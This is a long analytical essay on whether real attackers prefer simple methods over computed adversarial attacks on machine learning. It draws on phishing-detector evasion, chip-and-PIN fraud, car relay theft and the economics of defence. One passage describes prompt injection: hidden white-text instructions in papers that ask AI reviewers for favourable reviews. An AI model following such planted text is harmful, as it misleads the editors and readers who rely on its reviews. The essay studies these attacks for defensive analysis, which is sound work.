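Phishing is one setting where attackers have a model to defeat and money to gain by defeating it. Criminals copy well-known websites to collect people's passwords, and some security companies use machine learning to spot fake pages that look like a known brand's.

At a research seminar in Germany in July 2022, several people from industry told academics that "real attackers guess". The academics had mostly been studying attackers who calculate. In the usual laboratory attack, the attacker computes a gradient, which tells him how the model's error would change if he altered each part of the input slightly. The simplest version changes every part by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction makes the error larger:

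x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(f(x), y))

As in the sticker attack, J measures the error of the model f, here against the correct label y. The search that produced the stickers used a related but more elaborate method.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) brought academics and practitioners together to compare the two views. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, and found no real incident they could trace to adversarial examples or gradients. They then asked a well-known security company for data from a phishing detector it had deployed.

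In July 2022 alone, human experts had to check roughly 9,000 phishing pages that the detector could not classify confidently. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. They looked more closely at a small subset of the others and found that the criminals had used techniques that were decades old. The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* offers screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

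MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and one entry almost certainly describes the same work. The entry, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, doesn't name the paper, but it lists eleven tricks. Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?*, a notice of a 2023 talk by two of the paper's authors, gives the same number. The most common trick, with 25 cases, was to change the style of the company's name. Criminals also blurred the logo (23 cases), cropped the logo or another part of the image (20), left out the company name (16) and left out the logo (13). Less often, they stretched the logo, put a pattern behind it or disguised the login form. All the counts add up to 147, so if they refer to the 100 published pages, many pages combined tricks.

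None of this requires any knowledge of machine learning. A criminal who blurs a logo may not even know that a model analyzes it. He may know only that his last page stopped working and that this one still works.

According to the catalogue entry, these pages evaded the model that compares images, but other parts of the company's defences identified them as phishing. The study shows which tricks make the model uncertain, but not which ones make money for attackers.

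The way the researchers got their sample is a more serious problem. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how a commercial detector of this type works. It calculates a confidence score for whether a page imitates a particular brand, blocks the page if the score is high, and lets it through if the score is low. Only the pages in between go to human analysts. A criminal who used gradients would be trying to lower the score, and if he did it well, his page would go straight through without reaching the analysts. If the 2022 detector worked the same way, the researchers' sample contained only the pages with intermediate scores, and the most successful attacks were missing from it.

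The study still has some value. If gradient attacks were common, some would presumably fall short and end up in the sample, and the researchers found none that they recognised. But a faint computed pattern is hard to recognise by eye, and they studied only a small subset closely. Their presentation is more careful than the paper's title. On the last slides, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

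Draganovic and colleagues also tested whether such pages work on people. They obtained hundreds of screenshots of phishing pages from a security company whose detector had been unsure about them, and showed a selection to 126 participants without telling them that the study was about phishing. Most of the supplied pages were poorly made, and participants easily recognised some of the ones they saw, but other pages deceived most participants, including IT experts. An easy trick such as blurring a logo can therefore get a page past the model but still make customers suspicious. Criminals keep using such tricks, which suggests that enough customers don't notice, or that the pages are so quick to make that it hardly matters if many do.

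### When calculation is the slower method

Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect. The organisers ranked teams by how few queries they sent to the detector. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on what they already knew about the field. The third-placed team was the first to submit its solution, and the winning team was the last.

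Academic papers usually measure the difficulty of an attack by the number of queries it needs, and by that measure the winners had the easier attack. A criminal who pays his staff by the day might well prefer the third-placed team's. The submission times are only suggestive, because they don't show how many hours each team worked, but they do show that an attack needing fewer queries can take longer to produce a result. Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave any cost in dollars, and none measured human effort. Researchers who disagree about which route is easier have therefore mostly been arguing without the relevant figures.

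Attacks by calculation also face obstacles outside the laboratory. Facebook's spam detection, another of the paper's cases, has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that send many queries to learn how the system responds. A spammer doesn't find out immediately how the system classified a message, and has to get past every layer. An attacker who guesses also has to get past them all, but needs less information from the system.

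This difficulty is greater for software that looks for intruders in a company's network. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, point out that such software runs inside the company, where outsiders can't query it, so an attacker is very unlikely to have the access that a gradient attack requires. They know of no attacker who has used gradients against it, and think simple changes made blindly are more practical. They still test about 2,200 model configurations against gradient attacks, because they expect a design that survives an unrealistically strong attacker to survive a realistic one too.

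### Traffic cones and commercial cars

In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco who objected to driverless taxis found they could stop one by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. The car stayed still until somebody removed the cone. The activists didn't have to know how its software worked, and anyone who saw a video of the trick could repeat it.

This is probably the clearest case of people attacking a self-driving car by the easy route, and critics of the sticker can fairly cite it. But the activists were protesting, and they wanted people to see a stranded car with a cone on it. A secret method would have served them worse, so by the substitutes test from the comparison of skimming and theft, the cone was the better route as well as the easier one. We can learn little from the case about someone who wants a car to fail without anyone knowing why.

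Such a person would also have trouble getting the sticker to work. At the NDSS security conference in 2025, Ningfei Wang and colleagues presented the first large-scale test of published sign attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Earlier papers had mostly used academic models. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but they didn't carry over reliably to others, and the overall success rate was much lower than one would expect from the earlier papers.

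One likely reason is that many commercial systems remember a sign once they have detected it. A sticker that hides a stop sign then has to prevent every correct reading from the moment the sign comes into view. The same memory helps a fake sign, which may need to fool the system only once. An attacker who has read only the academic papers would therefore underestimate his chance of failure, and with it the difficulty of the attack. But the results also give critics a reason for caution, because somebody who owns the right car can test attacks on it until he finds one that works every time. He doesn't need a method that works on all cars.

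### Attacks made of ordinary words

In 2016, Microsoft released a Twitter chatbot called Tay that learned from its conversations, and users taught it to write racist posts by talking to it. This was data poisoning, which means planting data in a training set so that the trained model misbehaves. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) uses Tay as an example of an attack that ordinary people carried out without any algorithm.

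Attackers of newer language models have often taken easy routes too. In 2025, journalists found research papers whose authors had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in white or tiny text, asking for a favourable review. This is prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it in the hope that the model will follow it. The authors needed only a word processor. In the same year, OpenAI accused DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, of training on the output of OpenAI's models, which a customer can collect by asking questions. If the accusation is right, DeepSeek was able to copy the models' abilities without breaking into a computer to steal the models themselves.

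These cases fit the claim that attackers prefer simple methods, but the hidden instructions show that a simple method can also be subtle. White text on a white page is invisible to a human reader and leaves the rest of the paper unchanged. It gave the authors the secrecy that the sticker's defenders talk about, with almost no effort. The stop sign example makes it easy to confuse subtlety with difficulty because the subtle method there happens to be the hard one.

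### Attacks that nobody records

All of this evidence depends on somebody noticing the attack. People are much more likely to notice a cone on a car, a racist chatbot, or a badly made phishing page than a computed change that works as intended. Even if they notice the error that such a change causes, they may mistake it for an ordinary fault in the model.

If attackers carry out n attacks of some kind and each has an independent chance d of entering a public record, the chance that none does is (1 − d)ⁿ. With 50 attacks and a 10% chance of each being recorded, this is about 0.5%, so an empty record would be strong evidence that the attacks had not happened. With a 1% chance, it is about 60%, so an empty record would be unsurprising. Nobody knows d for gradient attacks, but it is probably lower than for attacks with cones.

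Records can also make sophisticated attacks look more common than they are. The 2023 version of the paper by Raff and colleagues reviews cases described as real-world attacks on machine learning, mostly from MITRE's catalogue. One of its categories covers attacks that academics carried out without malice, sometimes against products in use, where it is unclear who would want to do the same maliciously. These cases show that an attack is possible, but not that criminals use it.

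In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied phishing messages that had got past every layer of security at five companies and that people reported over ten months. They conclude that sophisticated evasion is increasing, and they had to build their own analysis tool to deal with cloaking, in which a site hides its phishing page from automated scanners. Their sample is also incomplete, because it contains only messages that a recipient recognised as phishing. But it shows that criminals will put in more work when they have to, as the work-averse model predicts once the old methods are no longer profitable.

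Cloaking also shows that attackers can put in extra effort without attacking the model. A criminal who can hide his page from the scanner doesn't need a pattern that would mislead the scanner. The extra work is ordinary web programming, which he already knows.

We learn least from the records about attackers who choose one valuable target and have the money to study it, including groups that work for governments. Allodi and colleagues exclude them from their model because they investigate the target in detail and tailor the whole attack to it, sometimes using flaws that nobody else knows about. These attackers account for a small fraction of all attacks, so leaving them out matters little when predicting mass attacks on home computers, but people who run a power station still need to consider them. Such a group will still choose the easier of two methods that would work equally well, but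 it may have very few suitable methods, because an attack that the target notices on the first day has failed. Nobody has publicly shown such a group using a computed adversarial example, but we should not expect a competent use of one to appear in the AI Incident Database.

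## Whether the easy route stays easier

Records of past attacks show which methods criminals preferred with the tools they had at the time. But a car or a payment card stays in use for years, so the easier-alternative argument holds only if the easy route also stays the easiest. It is too early to check this for stickers on stop signs. In older areas of security, researchers published some difficult attacks long enough ago that we can see what criminals did next.

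A harder route can overtake an easier one if somebody closes the easy route or if the hard one gets cheaper. Suppose that both do the same harm. The easy route costs e each time, while the hard one costs K once to develop and then h each time. After n uses, the hard route has cost less in total if

K + n × h < n × e

If e is £50, h is £30 and K is £20,000, the hard route becomes cheaper for the attacker only after 1,000 uses. If a new security measure raises e to £130, it becomes cheaper after 200. If e stays at £50 but somebody publishes most of the design, so that K falls to £2,000, it becomes cheaper after 100. But if h is higher than e, the hard route never becomes cheaper.

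### Chip cards and the fraud that moved

Displacement happens when attackers switch to another route, target or method after the one they were using is blocked. British payment cards are a good example because banks have counted the losses for decades. Before cards had chips, a criminal could copy the magnetic stripe, or steal a card and forge the signature. Britain introduced chip and PIN between 2003 and 2005 and made it mandatory in 2006, according to Murdoch's *Chip & PIN 5 years on* (2010). The chip was meant to stop copying, and the PIN to make stolen cards useless.

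Total British losses to card, cheque and online banking fraud fell from £563.1 million in 2004 to £491.2 million in 2006, then rose to £704.3 million in 2008, a quarter more than in 2004. *Chip and PIN is Broken* (Murdoch, Drimer and colleagues, 2010) reports that fraud with lost and stolen cards went down, while counterfeiting fell for only two years. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that chip and PIN "simply moved fraud, not eliminated it".

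Much of the fraud seems to have moved to "card-not-present" payments, which are made by internet, telephone or post and don't use the chip. In 2005, card-not-present fraud rose by 21% while total fraud fell by £60 million, according to IT Pro's *The rise (and fall) of Chip and PIN*. *Banks undermine chip and PIN security* (Bentham's Gaze, 2015) reports that card-not-present fraud had reached £331.5 million by 2014, or 69% of all British card fraud.

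Criminals also took copied cards to countries without chips, as skimmers still do. The new cards still had a magnetic stripe, and at first the chip itself held a copy of the stripe's data, so a criminal who tampered with a shop's terminal could record enough to make a stripe card. Even companies that sold chip-and-PIN equipment accepted that fraud had moved online and overseas, The Register (2010) reported. Banks later changed the data on the chip, and other countries adopted chips too. UK Finance credits this spread for the long fall in counterfeiting since 2008. Its figures for the last decade are these:

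| Type of card fraud | Losses in 2016 | Losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Card not present | £432.3m | £423.5m |
| Lost or stolen card | £96.3m | £109.8m |
| Account opened or taken over in another person's name | £40.0m | £54.0m |
| Counterfeit card | £36.9m | £4.7m |
| Card stolen in the post | £12.5m | £2.8m |
| Total | £618.1m | £594.9m |

The ranking of card fraud routes by losses has changed a great deal. Levi and Handley (2002) found that counterfeit cards had overtaken lost and stolen ones as a source of losses. By 2016 lost and stolen cards cost 2.6 times as much as counterfeits, and the gap has widened greatly since. Anyone who used the figures from around 2001 to decide which crime deserved attention would have picked counterfeiting, which has since nearly disappeared in Britain.

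It is harder to say how much fraud moved because of the chip. Levi and Handley also found that card-not-present fraud was very low in 1991 and had grown to 142 times that level before chip and PIN arrived. People were shopping more by phone and online, and criminals would have followed them anyway. Industry claims don't settle the question either. The chairman of a payments company told the Register, in *Industry groups leap to Chip and PIN's defence* (2010), that card fraud dropped by 48% in the year after chip and PIN came in, before fraudsters moved online. Murdoch and colleagues' total never fell more than 13% below its 2004 level, so he was presumably counting only some kinds of fraud.

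The recent figures have the same problem. Counterfeit losses fell by £32.2 million between 2016 and 2025. Losses from stolen cards and from accounts in other people's names rose by £27.5 million, which would suggest that 85% of the fraud moved. If we include the other two categories, both of which fell, the net rise is £9 million, or 28% of the fall in counterfeit losses. Neither percentage measures displacement, because other factors also affected losses in all these categories.

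This history weakens the claim that the easy route stays the easiest, but it adds little to the case for studying the sophisticated attack. Most of the criminals who left counterfeiting did not take up advanced electronics, since typing a stolen card number into a website is easier than copying the card. Similarly, if a city made its stop signs impossible to push over or cover, vandals might attack the traffic lights before they tried machine learning.

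### How much crime usually moves

Criminologists have studied displacement in many other settings. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means making a crime harder or riskier in a particular setting, for example with better locks or lighting. They found 102 evaluations that made it possible to look for displacement, with 574 observations in total. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations. In 27%, crime also fell in places or categories that the measure didn't cover, which is the opposite of displacement and is called diffusion of benefits. One possible reason is that offenders don't know exactly what the measure covers, as when a burglar doesn't know which streets have the new locks.

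Displacement is also usually incomplete when it occurs. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American organisation that publishes guides for police, concludes from this research that displacement tends to be smaller than the reduction in crime the measure achieved. Some offenders evidently give up, or commit fewer crimes, when their usual method stops working.

These numbers are rough. Two reviewers judged whether each observation was "consistent with" displacement, and the Center's *Appendix A* recommends treating the results as a general guide. The 574 observations are also not independent of one another, because each evaluation contributed more than five on average. Finally, an evaluation can find displacement only where somebody looked for it, so a study that counts burglaries in neighbouring streets will miss a burglar who has switched to card fraud.

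Fraud may also move more readily than burglary. A thief with a stolen card number can use it on a British or a foreign website without going anywhere, while a burglar has to get to know a new area. The criminology is a good reason not to assume that every attacker switches to another route when one closes, but the 26% figure shouldn't be applied to attacks on computers.

### The attack that the card industry called too complicated

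A thief with a stolen card could once walk into a shop and sign for the goods. Chip and PIN closed this very easy route, but in February 2010 Murdoch and colleagues at the University of Cambridge announced a way to reopen it.

When a customer pays in a shop, the terminal sends the PIN they type to the chip on their card, and the chip replies that it is right or wrong. Nothing in the system proves that the reply came from the chip. The researchers put a device between the terminal and a genuine card. The device passed along every message except the one with the PIN, and sent the terminal a reply that the PIN was correct, so any four digits worked. The card had received no PIN, so it proceeded as it would for a customer who signs.

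The bank should have been able to notice the contradiction. But the terminal's report mainly listed possible failures, and the terminal had detected none. The card's report often showed that it had not checked a PIN, but a bank could assume that the terminal had been unable to ask for one. British terminals were supposed to send banks enough information to tell these cases apart, and the experiment showed that the banks were not using it.

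The main parts were a circuit board for $189, a card reader for $8 and an interface chip for $2, connected to a laptop and a fake card. The researchers used their own cards on real terminals at three merchants. They tested cards from most major British banks, and the attack worked on all of them. The receipts were printed with "Verified by PIN", so a bank might refuse to refund a victim of the attack.

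The UK Cards Association, the industry's trade body, replied with the easier-alternative argument. In MoneySavingExpert's *Chip and PIN fraud danger uncovered* (2010), a spokeswoman said, "We believe this complicated method will never present a real threat." She added that anyone with somebody else's card could commit fraud much more simply and with much less risk. In Out-Law News' *PIN hack could leave cardholders exposed to losses, say researchers*, the association accepted that the attack was feasible but asked why anyone would bother, since a thief could use the card online without the PIN and would have only "a tiny window" before the owner reported the theft.

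The industry had already given Cambridge researchers this answer in 2008, when they showed that criminals could tap a shop's card terminal. A spokesman for APACS, then the payments association, said that skimming with a pinhole camera was easier. By 2010, Murdoch and colleagues write, criminals had carried out variants of the tapping attack.

The researchers disputed the industry's estimate of the attack's difficulty. The attack needed "undergraduate level electronics", according to the University of Cambridge Security Group's *EMV PIN verification “wedge” vulnerability*, and criminals had already shown more skill than that when they built miniature skimmers. Only one person had to design the device, because he could sell it to others who did not understand it, so K in the inequality above is shared among thousands of buyers. Murdoch and colleagues also disputed the argument that thieves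 have only a short window to use a stolen card. They pointed out that banks had paid for the PIN to stop people from using stolen cards, and would have had little reason to introduce it if thieves had no time to use them.

The researchers thought the attack might become one of the most attractive to criminals once banks stopped accepting magnetic stripes, though they did not claim it was already the easiest route. They also described how a criminal could shrink the equipment by cutting the chip out of a stolen card and mounting it in another card with a small processor, so that the whole device would look like an ordinary card.

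### Forty modified cards

In May 2011, the French banks' card organisation noticed that people in Belgium were using about a dozen cards stolen in France a few months earlier. A court ordered a forensic investigation, which Ferradi, Géraud and colleagues (2015) describe in *When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results*. Investigators found almost exactly the hypothetical device described in the Cambridge paper.

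Each forgery contained two chips. One came from a stolen card, and the other was a cheap programmable chip from a product for hobbyists, which sat between the stolen chip and the terminal. The criminals had wired the two together and glued them into the plastic of a second stolen card. They had also locked the hobby chip so that nobody could read its program. The finished card was slightly too thick but still fitted into a shop's terminal. Investigators X-rayed it and measured the power it used during a payment. The measurements showed that the hobby chip passed most of the terminal's commands on to the stolen chip, but answered by itself when the terminal sent the PIN.

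According to Ferradi's slides for *When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results*, the fraud involved 40 modified cards and 7,000 transactions, with a net loss of less than €600,000. That is at most about €86 a transaction and €15,000 a card. Finextra reported that French police arrested five people in 2011 and 2012. The criminals used each card about 175 times on average, and some cards still worked months after the theft, so this gang's window for using them was not tiny.

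The association's "never" was proved wrong after about 15 months, but its other claim held up better. A thief with a stolen card could use it online, most criminals preferred that kind of fraud, and €600,000 is roughly a thousandth of what Britain alone lost to card fraud in 2014. The case shows that a few skilled people will sometimes choose the harder route even while the easier one is open, but not that the harder route becomes the usual one. According to The Hacker News (2015), the industry has since fixed the flaw, at least in Europe, so the attack may have had little time to spread.

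It is also uncertain whether the gang got the idea from Cambridge. This is plausible, because the forgery closely matches the paper and the slides describe attackers of this kind as "well aware of academic publications". But some of the same researchers had briefly considered the attack in print in 2005, and some respondents to the 2010 paper claimed that the card companies had known of it since 2002. Murdoch and colleagues suspected that criminals might already have been using it, because customers kept telling them about thieves who had spent money with a stolen card without any chance to learn the PIN.

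The industry came to worry about publication. At the end of 2010 the association objected to the university hosting a student's research on the attack, and The Register (2010) reported that Ross Anderson, one of the student's supervisors, refused to remove it. The association had little reason to object if the method would never present a real threat.

### Relay attacks on keyless cars

Car theft followed a similar sequence. Manufacturers put small radio chips in keys so that a thief who copied the metal part or bypassed the lock could not start the engine. They later introduced passive keyless entry, which unlocks and starts the car while the key stays in the owner's pocket. Francillon, Danev and Capkun showed in *Relay Attacks on Passive Keyless Entry and Start Systems in Modern Cars* (2011) that these systems had created a new way to steal cars.

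The car sends a weak signal that normally reaches a key only within a metre or two. The key replies with a stronger signal that can travel up to 100 metres. In the attack, one person holds an antenna next to the door handle while another stands near the owner, perhaps in a supermarket. Their equipment relays the car's signal to the key over a cable or by radio. The key replies, and the door opens. The first person then repeats the process inside the car to start the engine.

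Better encryption does not help, because the thieves neither read nor change the messages. The flaw is that the car treats a reply from the right key as proof that the key is nearby. Francillon and colleagues tested ten car models from eight manufacturers and found all ten vulnerable. They opened and started cars with the key up to 50 metres away and out of sight, and on some systems the antenna worked as far as 8 metres from the key. The equipment cost between $100 and $1,000.

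Unlike the older methods, a relay doesn't require the thief to break a window, enter a house to find the key, or confront the owner. He also doesn't need to understand radio engineering if he can buy the equipment ready-made.

Thieves did take up relays, and the weakness has lasted. The survey *SoK: Stealing Cars Since Remote Keyless Entry Introduction* (2025) still lists relays among the old attacks that need workable solutions. Francillon and colleagues had already proposed a solution in 2011, in which the car measures how far away the key is. Relay thefts are much harder to count than thefts involving a stolen card. A bank has a record of each payment, but the owner of a missing car often can't tell whether the thief used a relay, a copied key or a tow truck. Any figure for relay theft therefore depends partly on guesses about how cars were stolen.

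### Spectre and other attacks that criminals left alone

Supporters of the easier-alternative argument have their own examples, of which the best known is probably Spectre, an attack that researchers disclosed in January 2018. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions it will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in the cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker who can run a program on the same machine can make the processor predict wrongly and read secret data, then infer that data by timing reads from different parts of memory.

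Nearly every modern processor was vulnerable to Spectre. Manufacturers and software companies went to great trouble to protect them, and some of the fixes made computers slower. Yet little or no criminal use of Spectre has come to light. A criminal who wants passwords can send a phishing email or use an old flaw that somebody hasn't patched, and either is much less work than timing a processor's cache.

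The critics would predict this, and it is fair evidence for them, but it has other possible explanations. The companies began to issue fixes at about the time Spectre was disclosed, so criminals never had a long period in which the attack was public and most machines were unprotected. Such an attack also leaves few traces, so someone may have used it unnoticed.

Payment cards are a less famous example. In 2007, two of the Cambridge researchers demonstrated a relay attack on chip cards that works on the same idea as the one on keyless cars. While a customer pays for a meal at a restaurant with a rigged terminal, the terminal passes the card's messages to an accomplice who is buying diamonds elsewhere. In their 2010 paper, Murdoch and colleagues mention criminal use of tapped terminals but not of this relay. They say its main inconvenience is that the criminal has to make his purchase at the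 same moment as the customer. A car thief doesn't have this problem, because the key replies whenever it receives the signal. The same technique can thus be less practical against one system than another, and a researcher could hardly have predicted the difference from the electronics alone.

### What a fair count would need

People who defend research on attacks tend to mention the forged cards and the stolen cars because criminals used those attacks. Ferradi and colleagues believed the smart card fraud they studied was the most sophisticated anyone had encountered, so by their own description it is an extreme case. As with skimming, the selection effect means that these examples show that a dismissed attack can become a real one, but not how often this happens. A list of only Spectre and its relatives would make it seem rarer than it is.

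We would want a base rate, the share of dismissed attacks that criminals eventually use. To estimate it, somebody would have to choose the attacks before looking at what became of them, for example by taking every attack presented at certain security conferences in certain years. The count should then include only those that critics dismissed because of an easier route. Many published attacks have no easier alternative, so whether criminals use them is irrelevant to this argument.

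We would also need to follow each attack for the same length of time. The forged cards surfaced little more than a year after the Cambridge announcement, but an attack that depends on another route being closed might not appear for ten years. If a company fixes the flaw before then, we have to stop following that attack at the fix, because we don't know what criminals would have done without it.

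The result would depend heavily on what counts as use. The chip-and-PIN attack was a success for criminals if use by one gang is enough, but a failure if the attack has to cause a noticeable share of all losses. Both definitions are reasonable, though a bank deciding how much to spend would care more about the second.

Undetected attacks would lower the count. If criminals use a share q of N published attacks, and a share d of those cases comes to light, the expected number of known cases is

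N × q × d

If criminals use 10% of 100 attacks and each attack they use has a 50% chance of being detected, we would expect to know of five and might wrongly conclude that the rate was 5%. Small samples are also unreliable. If criminals eventually use one dismissed attack in ten, and every use comes to light, there is still about a 35% chance that a set of ten dismissed attacks includes none that were used.

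Allodi and colleagues' figure for web attackers, which works out at 0.2% of publicly listed software flaws, is the closest thing to a base rate in the evidence so far. Such a low figure is a reason to doubt that a newly published attack will lead to crime. But the list covers every sort of flaw, including many in programs that few people use, and it does not record whether an easier route existed for each.

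## What a defence is worth while another route stays open

A hard attack may become the easiest one some day, but a designer has to decide what to protect now. The fourth step of the easier-alternative argument is that a defence against the harder attack is worth little while an easier route stays open. This is correct under a few simple assumptions, and most of the disagreement is about whether they hold.

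### The cheapest route

Suppose that an attacker has one goal, that several routes would achieve it equally well, and that he takes the cheapest. A defence then helps only if it raises the lowest cost he can find. Let c be the cost of the route that the defender wants to block, c′ its cost after the defence, and m the lowest cost among the other routes. The attacker pays the smaller of c and m before the defence and the smaller of c′ and m afterwards, so the defender gains

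min(c′, m) − min(c, m)

Suppose somebody wants cars to miss a stop sign. To use invented numbers, pushing the sign over costs him £10, including the risk of arrest, hiring a van and parking it in front of the sign costs £40, and designing a sticker costs £200. A better classifier might raise the cost of the sticker to £1,000, but this wouldn't increase what he has to spend, because he was going to push the sign over anyway. A stronger post that raises the cost of pushing it over to £100 increases what he has to spend by £30 rather than £90, because he would hire the van instead.

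The critics are right so far, but the result depends on what the defender has already done, as the table shows for four successive defences.

| Defence added | Push | Van | Sticker | Cheapest route | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £10 | £40 | £200 | £10 | |
| Stronger post | £100 | £40 | £200 | £40 | £30 |
| Bollards at the kerb | £100 | £300 | £200 | £100 | £60 |
| Even stronger post | £300 | £300 | £200 | £200 | £100 |
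| Better classifier | £300 | £300 | £1,000 | £300 | £100 |

The better classifier is worth nothing if the city buys it first and £100 if the city buys it last. The defender can therefore use the calculation to decide what to do first, but not to conclude that defending against the sticker will never be worthwhile. Raff and colleagues advise most companies against defending their models in this way for now, but they accept the same point in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They write that if a company improves only its ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually take the least effort, so they want companies to include robust models in their long-term plans.

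The calculation can also mislead anyone who applies it to one defence at a time. If the van cost £10 as well, neither a stronger post nor bollards would gain anything alone, but together they would gain £90 if each raised the cost of its route to £100. Somebody who rejected each defence because the other route was just as easy would leave both routes open permanently.

Raising the attacker's costs also doesn't always reduce harm. If a crash is worth £35 to him, the stronger post stops him because his cheapest remaining route costs £40, but if it is worth £60, he hires the van and causes the crash anyway. The post protects the public only from attackers who value a crash at between £10 and £40, and nobody knows how many there are.

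### Not knowing which route is cheapest

The defender in this example knows what every route costs the attacker. Real defenders usually know what their own measures cost but have to guess how hard each attack is. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models this uncertainty. A defender protects something valuable against several threats, which he ranks by how much he expects each to cost the attacker. The true costs vary around his estimates, and σ measures how widely. In each round, he chooses which threats to block. The attacker, who knows the true costs, then uses the cheapest threat still open if it is profitable.

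Böhme and Moore's worked example has 25 threats. The defender expects the cheapest to cost the attacker $15,000 and each of the others to cost $1,000 more than the one before. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000, and the asset is worth $1 million. They compare a defender who must choose all his defences at the start with one who can add more after each attack.

| | σ = 0 | σ = 1 | σ = 4 | σ = 8 |
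|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chance to choose: number of defences | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| One chance to choose: rounds with an attack | 0% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Can add defences later: number at the start | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Can add defences later: rounds with an attack | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |

With no uncertainty, the defender blocks the eleven cheapest threats. The last of those costs the attacker $25,000, so if he gains what the defender loses, the other fourteen aren't worth carrying out. With a little uncertainty, a defender who must choose all his defences at the start buys an extra one to be safe. With a lot, he buys none, because he has too little idea which to buy. A defender who can respond later starts with fewer defences and learns from the attacks which threats are cheap. At an uncertainty of σ = 1, he suffers more attacks than the defender who must choose at the start,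 but his return on security spending is 52.8% instead of 31.2%.

This supports the critics in one respect, since a company may be spending its money sensibly if it waits to defend against an expensive-looking attack until somebody uses it, even if the attack later succeeds. Böhme and Moore regard some of the security breaches in the news as a side effect of good strategy.

But waiting works only if the defender notices the attack, can absorb the loss, and can block the next attack soon afterwards. In the example, each attack costs 2.5% of the asset's value. The first successful attack on a stop sign could kill somebody, and people other than the car's manufacturer would bear much of that loss. Böhme and Moore warn that their model leaves out such losses to the public. An error caused by a computed sticker may also look like an ordinary mistake by the car, so the manufacturer might not learn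 that this route had become easy. And the manufacturer can't add a robust classifier in the next round if nobody has worked out how to build one.

Böhme and Moore illustrate their model with chip and PIN, after which British card fraud moved to other routes faster than the banks had foreseen. Many banks later gave customers card readers that check the PIN for online payments too, which corresponds to the model's second round. In a diagram with hypothetical costs, Böhme and Moore put tapping a shop's terminal and relaying its messages among the most expensive threats. Criminals did tap terminals, so a defender who trusted that ranking would have been surprised.

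A defender can also reduce the uncertainty himself. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) adds the security work a company does before releasing its software, and treats this work as both reducing the defender's uncertainty about his weaknesses and making attacks more expensive.

### Attackers who can't use the cheap route

The lowest-cost calculation treats all attackers as identical, but the resulting error is limited if they differ only in skill. Suppose a student already has software that designs stickers, so a sticker costs him £5. The better classifier raises the cost of his cheapest attack by only £5, because he can still push the sign over for £10. As long as a £10 route is open to everyone, defending another route can't raise any attacker's lowest cost by more than £10.

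Differences in access matter more. An intruder in another country might need an expensive flight to reach the sign, so the push would cost him £1,000, but he could break into the car's software for £300. Protecting the software so that breaking in costs £2,000 would raise the cost of his cheapest attack by £700, from £300 to the £1,000 push. If one attacker in a hundred is like him and the others are like the man with the van, protecting the software gains £7 per attacker on average, while the stronger post gains £29.70. The post should still come first unless it costs more than about four times as much as protecting the software.

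This doesn't justify a defence against the sticker, because anybody who can get close enough to put a sticker on a sign can also push it over. The value of that defence depends on attackers with a different goal, such as the one in the earlier comparison who wants a single manufacturer's cars to fail for weeks without anyone noticing. Neither the push nor the van would achieve that, so neither is an option for him. The £200 sticker may then be his cheapest route, and a defence that raises its price to £1,000 increases his costs by up to £800, or less if he would give up at a lower price.

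Software has both kinds of case. Raff and colleagues point out that a malware author can get past modern antivirus programs without computing anything, by using ready-made "packing" tools that disguise the contents of a file. Likewise, somebody who wanted a hospital to treat a healthy patient for cancer could change the medical record much more easily than they could alter the scan undetected. In these examples, as with the sign, nearly everyone who could use the hard route could also use the easy one. But an intruder who has already stolen a company's model has done most of the work of attacking it. Attacking the model may then be easy for that intruder, even though it would be the hardest route for somebody starting from nothing.

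The calculation also assumes that attackers know every route and will switch to the next one when a defence blocks their first choice. Usually not all of them switch, so the stronger post may be worth more than £30.

### One defence for several routes

A defence may also block more than one route. Suppose a car stores a map of every stop sign in the city and stops wherever the map shows one, even if its camera misses the sign or reads it as a speed limit. The push, the van and the sticker would then all fail unless the attacker also tampered with the map. If that adds £50 to the cost of each route, his cheapest route rises from £10 to £60 and the defender gains the full £50. A classifier that resists only stickers would gain the defender nothing, because the cheapest route would still cost £10.

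It would therefore be a mistake to reject the map because one of the attacks it prevents is unlikely. The map also provides the strongest version of the objection that a car that can handle a missing sign should be able to handle an altered one. But the map only works if the car follows it over the camera when the two disagree. It doesn't help with a sign that workers put up this morning, and if the car follows whichever source is more cautious, somebody can still halt traffic with a fake stop sign. An intruder who can edit the map would also have a new route of attack across the whole city. The sign memory in many commercial cars has a similar weakness to fake signs.

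Böhme and Moore's model includes links of this kind, since having one defence can make another cheaper or more expensive to add. A company that ranks each defence separately, by the attack it was meant for, will miss both effects.

### How common attacks have to be

All these calculations leave out the drawbacks of the defence. Many methods of making a model robust also make it less accurate on ordinary inputs, and a car sees many more ordinary signs than doctored ones.

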